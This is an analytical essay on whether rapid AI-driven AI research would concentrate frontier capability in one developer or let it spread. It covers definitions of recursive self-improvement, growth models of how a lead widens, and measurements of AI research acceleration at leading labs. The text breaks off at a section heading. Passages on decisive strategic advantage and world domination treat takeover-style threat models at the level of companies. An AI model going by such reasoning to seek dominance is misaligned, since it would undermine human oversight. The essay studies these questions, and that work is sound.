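# Access to frontier AI after rapid recursive self-improvement: diffusion or concentration

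## What is in dispute, and how far AI-driven AI research has gone

Companies that develop artificial intelligence now use their own systems to do much of their AI research. If those systems help build better ones, which then speed up the research further, the strongest AI could improve much faster than it has so far. People who study this prospect disagree about who would then be able to use the most advanced abilities. Some expect them to stay with the one or two developers that reach them first, while others expect them to spread, as most technologies have, through products, imitation and falling prices. The dispute is about *frontier capability*, meaning what the strongest existing AI systems can do at a given date, whether or not their developers have released them.

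### Recursive self-improvement, intelligence explosion, takeoff

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems. A model writes and runs the code for an experiment, then helps decide which change to the training process to keep. The next model, trained with that change, does the same work faster or does work the earlier one could not. People who discuss RSI often do not say how much each round adds to capability.

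In a July 2026 note, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed how people use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, use it for any feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. People who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether RSI has begun. OpenAI writes of "progress toward RSI" and "full RSI", as if RSI were a matter of degree. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) suspected that RSI had become OpenAI's "new AGI", a reference to artificial general intelligence, an older goal with just as many definitions. The METR researchers stopped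 using RSI as a technical term and look at the strength of the feedback instead.

An *intelligence explosion* is RSI strong enough to make AI progress accelerate without matching growth in human researchers or hardware. Feedback alone does not guarantee one. Better AI makes further improvements easier to find, but the easiest ones are found first, which leaves harder ones. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. METR is least certain about how much a gain in capability raises the rate of algorithmic progress. An acceleration could also stall for lack of data, experiments, or computing power to train and run models. The METR researchers found none of these reasons overwhelming, and wrote that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

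*Takeoff speed* is how fast capabilities rise, in calendar time, once AI does most AI research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or more. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months.

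### Four things that "concentration" can mean

*Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, by Matthew Barnett, separates three kinds of concentration that people often conflate. Development is concentrated when a few firms or governments build most of the leading models, as measured by their share of computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs. Service provision is concentrated when a few companies run models for everybody else. A monopoly in development need not lead to one in services, because the sole developer could license its model to hundreds of hosts. Control concerns who decides what the systems do. At one extreme, every major system would obey one head of government. At the other, billions of users would each set their own tasks, which they could do even if they all rented from the same few companies. Barnett thought development was becoming concentrated and service provision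 was consolidating, while control remained fairly diffuse.

Barnett's scheme omits *value capture*, the share of a technology's benefit that a given party keeps as profit or income. Value capture can be diffuse when the dimensions in the scheme are concentrated, or the reverse. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨 [Yang], 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's prospectus, described a worry that AI-assisted research will also hasten the fall in the price of running models. Revenue would then hold up only if usage grew fast enough to offset the price cuts. In such a market, a handful of companies could do all the frontier development while their customers received most of the benefit.

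A commenter on Barnett's essay objected that the three respects form a chain of dependence, because whoever develops or hosts the models can cut off everyone else during a takeoff. The commenter expected them to do so. Barnett replied that Amazon has the final say over the servers it rents out, but it depends on its customers' payments and cannot use all the servers itself, so in practice the customers decide what runs on them. Contracts and law might one day bind the host of an AI as they bind a bank that holds a depositor's money. Barnett granted that an observer could misjudge who has control, since a company might take back all the systems it hosts with little harm to itself, or a government might nationalise them. That would show that control had been concentrated all along, and the categories would still apply.

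They would, but the users would still be cut off. The reassuring part of the reply depends on the host needing revenue from customers. Unlike Amazon, a developer doesn't need that revenue if its models are worth more doing its own research than serving customers and it can raise capital in the meantime. Strong RSI is the development most likely to create that situation.

### From Good to Bostrom

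The statistician I. J. Good stated the basic argument in a 1965 essay about the first "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument leaves open whether one laboratory or many would own the machines.

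In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* over whether a single AI project could overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expected a local takeoff, in which one project's AI, once it could improve its own design, might go from unremarkable to more capable than the rest of the world before anyone else could respond. He compared this threshold to that of a nuclear pile, where a tiny change in the multiplication factor separates a reaction that dies out from one that grows by itself. Hanson, an economist, expected a global takeoff. He argued that farming and industry had sped up economic growth through innovations that many people made and copied. He expected AI projects to buy, borrow and steal from one another in the same way, so that no single project could outgrow the economy that supplied it.

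Much of the disagreement was about what intelligence is made of. If it rests on a few deep insights, one team can find them and keep them to itself for a while, but if it rests on a great mass of accumulated knowledge and small improvements, no team can gather them all alone. Current models partly support both views. A fairly general method produces them, as Yudkowsky might have hoped, but it works only with enormous quantities of other people's text and a worldwide chip supply chain, which is closer to Hanson's view.

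Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the local outcome a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. This is much more than market leadership, since a company could take most of an industry's profits for decades without coming close to world domination. Whether the front-runner gets such an advantage depends, in Bostrom's account, on how long the takeoff lasts compared with how far behind the next project is. In a later remark that Barnett's essay quotes, the AI researcher Richard Ngo preferred to drop the terms "fast" and "slow" and place takeoffs on a spectrum from concentrated, within one organisation in one country, to distributed across many.

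### The two positions today

On one view, a fast intelligence explosion would let a developer whose AI does the research pull away from rivals that still depend on people. The developer would have good reason to keep its best systems to itself, which would widen the internal-external gap between what it uses and what it lets others use. Sales forces, brands and long contracts protect established companies now, but they would give them little protection against a firm that could put millions of capable AI workers onto any problem it chose. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, drew a modest form of this conclusion, that early access to its own models and a large budget for running them could compound a laboratory's research lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale as a bet on the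 same mechanism. On this reading, "closing the loop" is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage it.

On the other view, capital, distribution and product work would still determine who benefits. A better model earns nothing until someone has the chips to run it, customers willing to rely on it, and software that fits it to a job. Followers learn from whatever the leader releases, and competition passes some of the gain on to buyers. According to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, business customers can use more capable models to fix a process that used to take too much specialist time, or to enter a market they could not previously serve at a profit. Yang mentions advice to AI laboratories to embed themselves in companies' workflows and charge for solutions or results instead of for each piece of text. Favaro and Clark, who take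 full RSI seriously, also expect that achieving it would not by itself immediately change industrial production or how markets function. They think the slowest steps would still set the pace for most people.

### Where AI-driven research stands in late 2026

The leading laboratories have shifted much of their research work to AI within about a year. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the total running time of coding agents at the company was below total human working time until June. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was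 using more than $600 worth of model time a day. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much model output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

The 3.1 figure counts agents' running time, so it does not mean that AI did three times as much research as the staff. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that it amounts to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, and several agents may be running at once. Anthropic says its own eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that the company's Mythos Preview model raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true effect was somewhat smaller.

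There is a further gap between faster staff and faster progress. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives its size. If a share *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If nine tenths of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole goes about 5.3 times faster. Even if that nine tenths took no time, the whole would be only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before. At Anthropic, for example, human code review already became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

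The part of AI research that remains slow is mostly judgement. Claude is very good at reaching a goal that someone else has set. In a standing test at Anthropic, a model has to make the training code of a small AI run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Another project studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of a performance gap in about a week, and Claude agents then closed 97% of it. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

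Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour, and asked models for a better next step. A judging model preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from the previous November. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The models therefore help most where researchers go wrong, and the second result deserves as much weight as the first.

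OpenAI's evidence is similar. The company says it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Over the six months before the September report, though, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

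Agent use is an input to AI research, while the dispute is about the output, specifically whether models are improving faster and whether AI is the reason. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) separates inputs from outputs and includes a capability index among the outputs. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

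The most direct measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR accepts access and free model use but no payment for such work, as reported in Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Its best estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models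 from all developers gives 1.4.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means the rate is twice the old one with AI's help and would be about 1.2 times the old one without it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The current acceleration is RSI in the broad sense, and it is strong enough to matter. It is not yet an intelligence explosion, because that would require the rate to keep rising, and a single doubling could be a step up to a new steady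 pace.

Anthropic expects AI-driven acceleration of AI research to rise. Its safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains in detail. The threshold is two years of progress at the baseline pace achieved in one year, which the policy distinguishes from doubling researchers' productivity. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one. On 9 November 2026, it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on how fast it was progressing overall and on the models it expected to build, not on the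 observed behaviour of its current ones. The filing gives no date or size for the expected acceleration.

In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed that threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

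Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material that might help other developers go faster. It evidently believes that its rivals could use what it has learned about speeding up research, and that it can keep at least some of that from them.

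## How takeoff speed changes the size of a lead

The faster a field moves, the more a rival loses by lacking the leader's knowledge. In a slow field, a developer six months ahead has a slightly better product. If software becomes twice as efficient every month, the same six months put the leader far beyond anything its rivals can run. The *calendar lead*, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level, is the same in both fields, but the *capability gap*, the difference in ability on the same date, is much larger in the fast one.

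### The growth equation

Let *A* be the efficiency of a developer's AI software, so that when *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful AI work. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, research input per month is proportional to *A*, because doubling *A* doubles the number of automated researchers the chips can run.

But improvements also get harder to find. The balance between these two forces depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times *A* doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The parameter comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare the feedback from automated researchers with diminishing returns.

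Call the cumulative research input *I*. By the definition of *r*, *A* is proportional to *I*^*r*, so the growth rate of *A* is *r* times the growth rate of *I*. The growth rate of *I* is the new input divided by the total so far, or *A*/*I* in suitable units. Since *I* is proportional to *A*^(1/*r*),

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A* / *A*^(1/*r*) = *A*^(1 − 1/*r*).

With *r* = 2, each doubling of *A* requires about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many automated researchers work on it, so it takes about 70% as long. With *r* = 1/2, each doubling requires four times as much research, so it takes twice as long even with twice as many researchers. With *r* = 1, the research required doubles along with the number of researchers, so every doubling takes equally long.

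### A six-month lead on three paths

Suppose a follower makes the same progress as the leader six months later, without the leader's help. Real followers do get help, but leaving it out isolates the effect of takeoff speed.

With *r* = 1/2, growth is linear. If the level is proportional to the number of months since the start, a leader six months ahead has twice the follower's level after 12 months (12/6), but only 1.11 times its level after 60 months (60/54). The absolute difference stays constant but matters less as both levels rise.

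With *r* = 1, growth is exponential and the ratio between leader and follower stays at 2^(delay/doubling time). If software doubles every six months, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2. If it doubles every month, the same lead is a factor of 2^6, or 64.

With *r* = 2, growth accelerates so strongly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. *A* is proportional to 1/(time left)², where time left is the time until that date. The ratio of the leader's *A* to the follower's is (1 + delay/time left)². With a six-month delay, this ratio rises from 2.25 with twelve months left to 49 with one month left.

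| Returns to research | Shape of growth | Leader divided by follower, six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/2 | Linear | 2 after 12 months, 1.11 after 60 months |
| *r* = 1, doubling every six months | Exponential | 2 throughout |
| *r* = 1, doubling every month | Exponential | 64 throughout |
| *r* = 2 | Accelerating | 2.25 with 12 months left, 49 with one month left |

A lead can therefore be enormous without any acceleration. Steady monthly doubling produces a wider gap than the accelerating path does a month before its formula breaks down. On an exponential path, doubling the growth rate squares the ratio between leader and follower for a given lead time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adopts an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a six-month lead is a factor of about 1.7, and at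 twice the rate it is a factor of 3. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) considers a simple tenfold speed-up that would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old rate, and the ratio would be 3^5, or 243.

These ratios measure efficiency, so they have to be converted to show differences in ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each increase in effective computing power by a factor of about 2.7 has added 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. If software gains count the same way, a factor of 2 is worth about 4.5 points and a factor of 64 about 27. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so a follower 27 points behind would be worse off than someone still using 3.7 Sonnet against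 a rival with Opus 4.8. This comparison extrapolates from a relationship fitted to existing models, and a follower with many more chips could make up some of the difference.

### What happens when progress runs into a ceiling

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The formula is useful only until a factor it omits becomes dominant, and the most familiar candidate is an upper limit on *A*.

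Suppose the exponential path with monthly doubling has a ceiling at 1,000 times the level where the fast growth starts. The growth rate falls in proportion to the remaining room, which produces an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The follower stays at level 1 for six months after the leader starts, then climbs the same curve. By then the leader is at about 60. Twelve months after the leader's start, the leader is at 804 and the follower at 60, a ratio of 13. After eighteen months they are at 996 and 804, a ratio of 1.2.

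With these numbers, the leader is more than ten times ahead for about nine months. The follower then catches up without receiving any help or ever moving faster than the leader did. A higher ceiling would delay this, but with monthly doubling it would have to be a thousand times higher to add ten months. What the leader can do while it is ahead, and whether any of the results last after the follower catches up, are separate questions from how software grows.

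The follower and the leader end up level only if both face the same ceiling. Ord lists several possible limits. Some apply to everyone, since even the best possible reasoner would need to run experiments, could not predict chaotic systems, and would have limited energy and matter. Others depend on the type of chip, the approach to building AI, the available training data, or the system that began the process. Ord therefore leaves open whether all intelligence explosions would end at the same level. A follower with worse data could stall permanently below the leader, and a follower with a better approach could pass it.

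### How long one trip round the loop takes

Ord's main contribution concerns a different limit, set by how long each round of improvement takes. The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, but an AI system has to finish an improvement before its successor can use it. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*. Finitely many generations add up to a finite amount of progress, however much each improves on the last, so capability could diverge by a given date only if infinitely many generations fit in before it.

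In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how that could happen. If AI did the work of doubling computer speeds, and ran on the faster computers, the first doubling might take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. All the doublings would be over in four years. This only works if the times shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. If the doublings took 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time would grow without limit.

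Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades to design, and a better way of pretraining a model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that feeds it tasks and tools, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes a good researcher, and the gains soon run out.

The size of a lead depends as much on how long each generation takes as on how much each generation improves. A follower six months behind is one generation behind if a generation takes six months, and six generations behind if it takes one month. If each generation is twice as good as the last, the leader's system is 2 times as good as the follower's in the first case and 64 times as good in the second. The shortest achievable generation time therefore limits how high this ratio can rise, provided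 the gain per generation doesn't keep growing.

Ord sketches an explosion in several phases. Software first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, the generation time falls towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth is exponential again at a much faster rate, and it finally flattens as software approaches its ceiling. A six-month lead would start as a small, stable multiple, grow during the handover to AI, stay large during the fast exponential phase, and then shrink towards nothing.

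The gap between a leader and a rival a fixed time behind can widen even if growth never reaches infinity in finite time, as in Ord's example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as *e*^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months. A leader's measure would be about 6 times that of a rival six months behind after six months, and about 220 times after twelve. Ord expects a wider gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

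### Is the feedback strong enough?

All of this arithmetic started from the assumption that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues drop it. They ask when progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their condition, in simplified form, is

(return to research) × (proportional rise in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per proportional rise in efficiency) > 1.

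They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while staff numbers and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled. For the last term they use the 6.5 points above. The condition then holds if one more point on the capability index raises research effort by at least 15%. Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

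Their rough estimate of the actual figure is about 9% a point, which comes from spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit when 3.7 Sonnet came out, and take at face value the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. Multiplying through gives about 0.6, which is below the condition's threshold of 1. Software progress would therefore slow down if staff and chips were frozen, and a lead of a fixed number of months would be worth less and less.

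But 9% is an average over a period in which AI's usefulness rose steeply. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest point may be worth more than 9%, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. That growth suggests the company finds the agents valuable, but it also means the research input behind recent progress has grown faster than headcount.

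An acceleration could start and then stop, which the paper calls a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model needs two procedures that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that one free, the total cost would only halve. Or the procedure that AI improves may have little room for improvement. For example, code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double its performance. A leader that enters a spurt first also stalls first, and a follower on the same path then narrows the gap, as it would under a ceiling.

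The lead may also differ by type of work. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely where a computer can easily check the answer, as in software and mathematics, than in messier fields. An AI that is very good at making training code faster could speed up AI research without becoming much better at running a hospital. Its developer could then be years ahead in some abilities but only months ahead in most of what its customers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues still warn that developers with "relatively small gaps in technical skill" could end up far apart in effective capability and power.

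### Two kinds of progress, and the slower one sets the pace

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring AI software with a single quantity *A*. If software counts only as efficiency, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks.

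Neither margin can stand in for the other. If efficiency rises alone, the automated tasks become almost free and people hold up everything else. If capability rises alone, the same computing power spreads over more tasks and the automated workforce doesn't grow. Tadepalli assumes that the rate of progress is proportional to *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β), where *R* is research output. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each margin then has its own returns:

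*r*(efficiency) = λη/β

*r*(capability) = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

When the technology level *A* rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do falls by μ%. The last term, σ, measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. The smaller of the two returns sets the pace in the long run, and a software-driven intelligence explosion happens only if that return exceeds 1. When λ and η both equal 1, the formula for efficiency reduces to *r* = 1/β, and if efficiency has the smaller return, growth follows the equation above.

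Tadepalli estimates the returns by comparing growth rates. Efficiency on fixed tasks has grown by about 0.92 log points a year (roughly 2.5-fold) and research staff by 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Based on his estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. He estimates the capability returns at 3.45.

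Both figures are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He says 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. Efficiency was the slower margin in 80% of the draws, which is a more robust result. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

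However, returns just above 1 make little difference to a lead. Under the growth equation, the growth rate doubles when *A* rises by a factor of 2^(*r*/(*r* − 1)). That is a fourfold improvement if *r* = 2, but about a 40,000-fold improvement if *r* = 1.07, and software might reach a ceiling long before then. A developer with returns of 1.07 would therefore grow almost exponentially, and a six-month lead would keep it ahead by a nearly constant multiple. Tadepalli lists other central estimates of the returns to software research, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. At 1.89, the growth rate would double after a 4.4-fold improvement, so a lead could widen quickly.

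Tadepalli's model covers only AI thinking replacing human thinking. It leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, and a shortage of computing power for either could stop an intelligence explosion that the two returns would otherwise allow.

### Naam's sceptical case

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam expects AI to advance far faster than almost any other technology, but he doesn't expect a sudden explosion soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

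That shortfall is much bigger than the factor of 1.7 that Cunningham and colleagues find (15% needed, 9% achieved), although Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites their model. Much depends on how accurate the engineers' reported fourfold gain is, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain over those 16 points were between 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold, the loop would be 5 to 10 times too weak, as Naam says. In a METR survey that the paper cites, technical workers put their own gain from AI at 1.4-fold to 2-fold, so Naam's range is at the pessimistic end of the evidence but still within it.

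Smith (2026) summarises four arguments for this view in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. One is that AI can still automate only short stretches of research, which OpenAI's data on how often people have to step in support. In Tadepalli's model, though, the outcome depends on how fast the human share of the work shrinks, not on its present size. If research contains many more long tasks than METR's test suite does, each doubling of AI's time horizon automates less of it. Even at the least favourable value Tadepalli considers for this effect, with his other inputs unchanged, the capability returns would be about 1.4. Naam's argument would be stronger if AI's time horizon were growing more slowly on real research than on the tests, but nobody has published a good measurement of that.

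Naam also argues that research has diminishing returns, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith cites, likewise find that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. All three growth models already include diminishing returns. Research inputs that triple each year while efficiency also triples are what *r* = 1 predicts, as long as people and investors supply the inputs. It is unclear what happens when better software supplies a growing share of them. The diminishing-returns argument is stronger for chips, because software can't copy them.

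Naam's remaining argument, that progress shows no sign of accelerating, has held up least well. He made it in September, and in November METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic, which commissioned METR's report, was about to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. But Garicano and Imas, who doubt that an explosion is coming, also find that AI progress has accelerated.

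Even if progress had not accelerated, the steady trend Naam saw would have been weak evidence against an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and below 1 its effect dies away. A system can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for instance because the researchers were very productive to begin with. METR's doubling is therefore weak evidence of an explosion. Ord similarly concludes from the mathematics that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or exclude an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

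The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view from Naam. In Smith's account, Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, which AI has recently become superb at, because a computer can check the results and a model can practise thousands of times. His example is OpenAI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the fastest gains where results are easy to check. Patel further claims that most AI research is like that, but the models' weakness at choosing what to work on is, for now, evidence against this claim.

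A six-month lead could become much more valuable even if Naam is right that there will be no intelligence explosion. The ratio of the leader's capabilities to a follower's depends on the growth rate. If progress speeds up once and then continues at the faster rate, the ratio stays higher, at least until progress nears a ceiling. Naam's argument is strongest against the growth curve on which the leader's advantage increases without limit.

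### Can a slow takeoff give a decisive advantage?

Bostrom's account suggests that a slow takeoff would give rivals time to catch up before anyone gained a decisive strategic advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, challenged that inference in a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He argued that forces with technology a few decades ahead of their opponents' have often won overwhelmingly, and that a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would still greatly speed up progress. A lead of a few years, or even months, could then hold as much technology as several decades did before, so the leader could gain a decisive advantage without an AI that became superhuman overnight.

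The argument works only if the lead keeps most of its calendar length as progress speeds up, and Kokotajlo later withdrew that step. In a note added to the post, he said the original contained a big mistake. His review of the post explained that he had not distinguished between two sources of a lead. A project can be ahead because it produces ideas faster than its rivals, or because it hoards ideas they haven't yet found. When everyone's research speeds up, rivals also rediscover hoarded ideas sooner.

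The size of the lead depends on when each developer gets the speedup. Suppose the leader is six months ahead at the old pace, and AI then makes research ten times faster. If both developers get the faster tools on the same day, the capability gap stays the same, but the follower can cover it in about 18 days. If each developer speeds up only when its own models reach the necessary level, the follower speeds up six months after the leader. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace, and its calendar lead is still six months.

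The ratios worked out earlier all assume the second arrangement, in which nobody benefits from a rival's tools. Kokotajlo's conclusion holds under that assumption, and a takeoff lasting years could still produce a decisive gap. Reality is likely to fall between the two arrangements. If the follower gets equally good tools one month after the leader, the gap grows from six months of progress at the old pace to fifteen, which the follower can then cover in six weeks. Cutting the wait for the tools from six months to one shrinks the final gap by three quarters, more than eliminating the follower's original six-month deficit would.

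## How followers catch up, and how far behind they are

How soon a follower gets tools as good as the leader's depends on how the leader's progress reaches it. A *follower* is a developer behind the frontier that advances partly by using what the leader has already found or released. It can read the leader's papers, hire the leader's staff, rent the leader's models to do research, train its own models on their outputs, or steal the leader's models.

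Most followers are short of chips as well as knowledge. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at developers with about a tenth of the computing power of the frontier companies. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A route to catching up works only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because equal benefits would leave the tenfold difference in computing power unchanged.

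### Published ideas and people who change jobs

Even when a developer publishes no details about a new model, followers learn from its release that the capability is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, one of these models, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative figure of ten times as many for o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

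But a follower that knows how a method works still has to train a model, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving. If software efficiency doubled every month, the follower would fall behind by a factor of 8 in those three months alone. Followers also have to find out which ideas work. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed the need to experiment.

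People who change employers bring knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed. But researchers move both to and from the leading laboratories, and the leaders pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The leaders also use followers' ideas. According to *America First*, an essay about the Chinese model Kimi K3, Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that are now central to the architecture of American models. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas comes close to making up for having a tenth of the computing power. Hiring may also become less useful as AI agents take over more of the research, since fewer employees would know the details that a rival wants.

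### Renting the leader's model as a researcher

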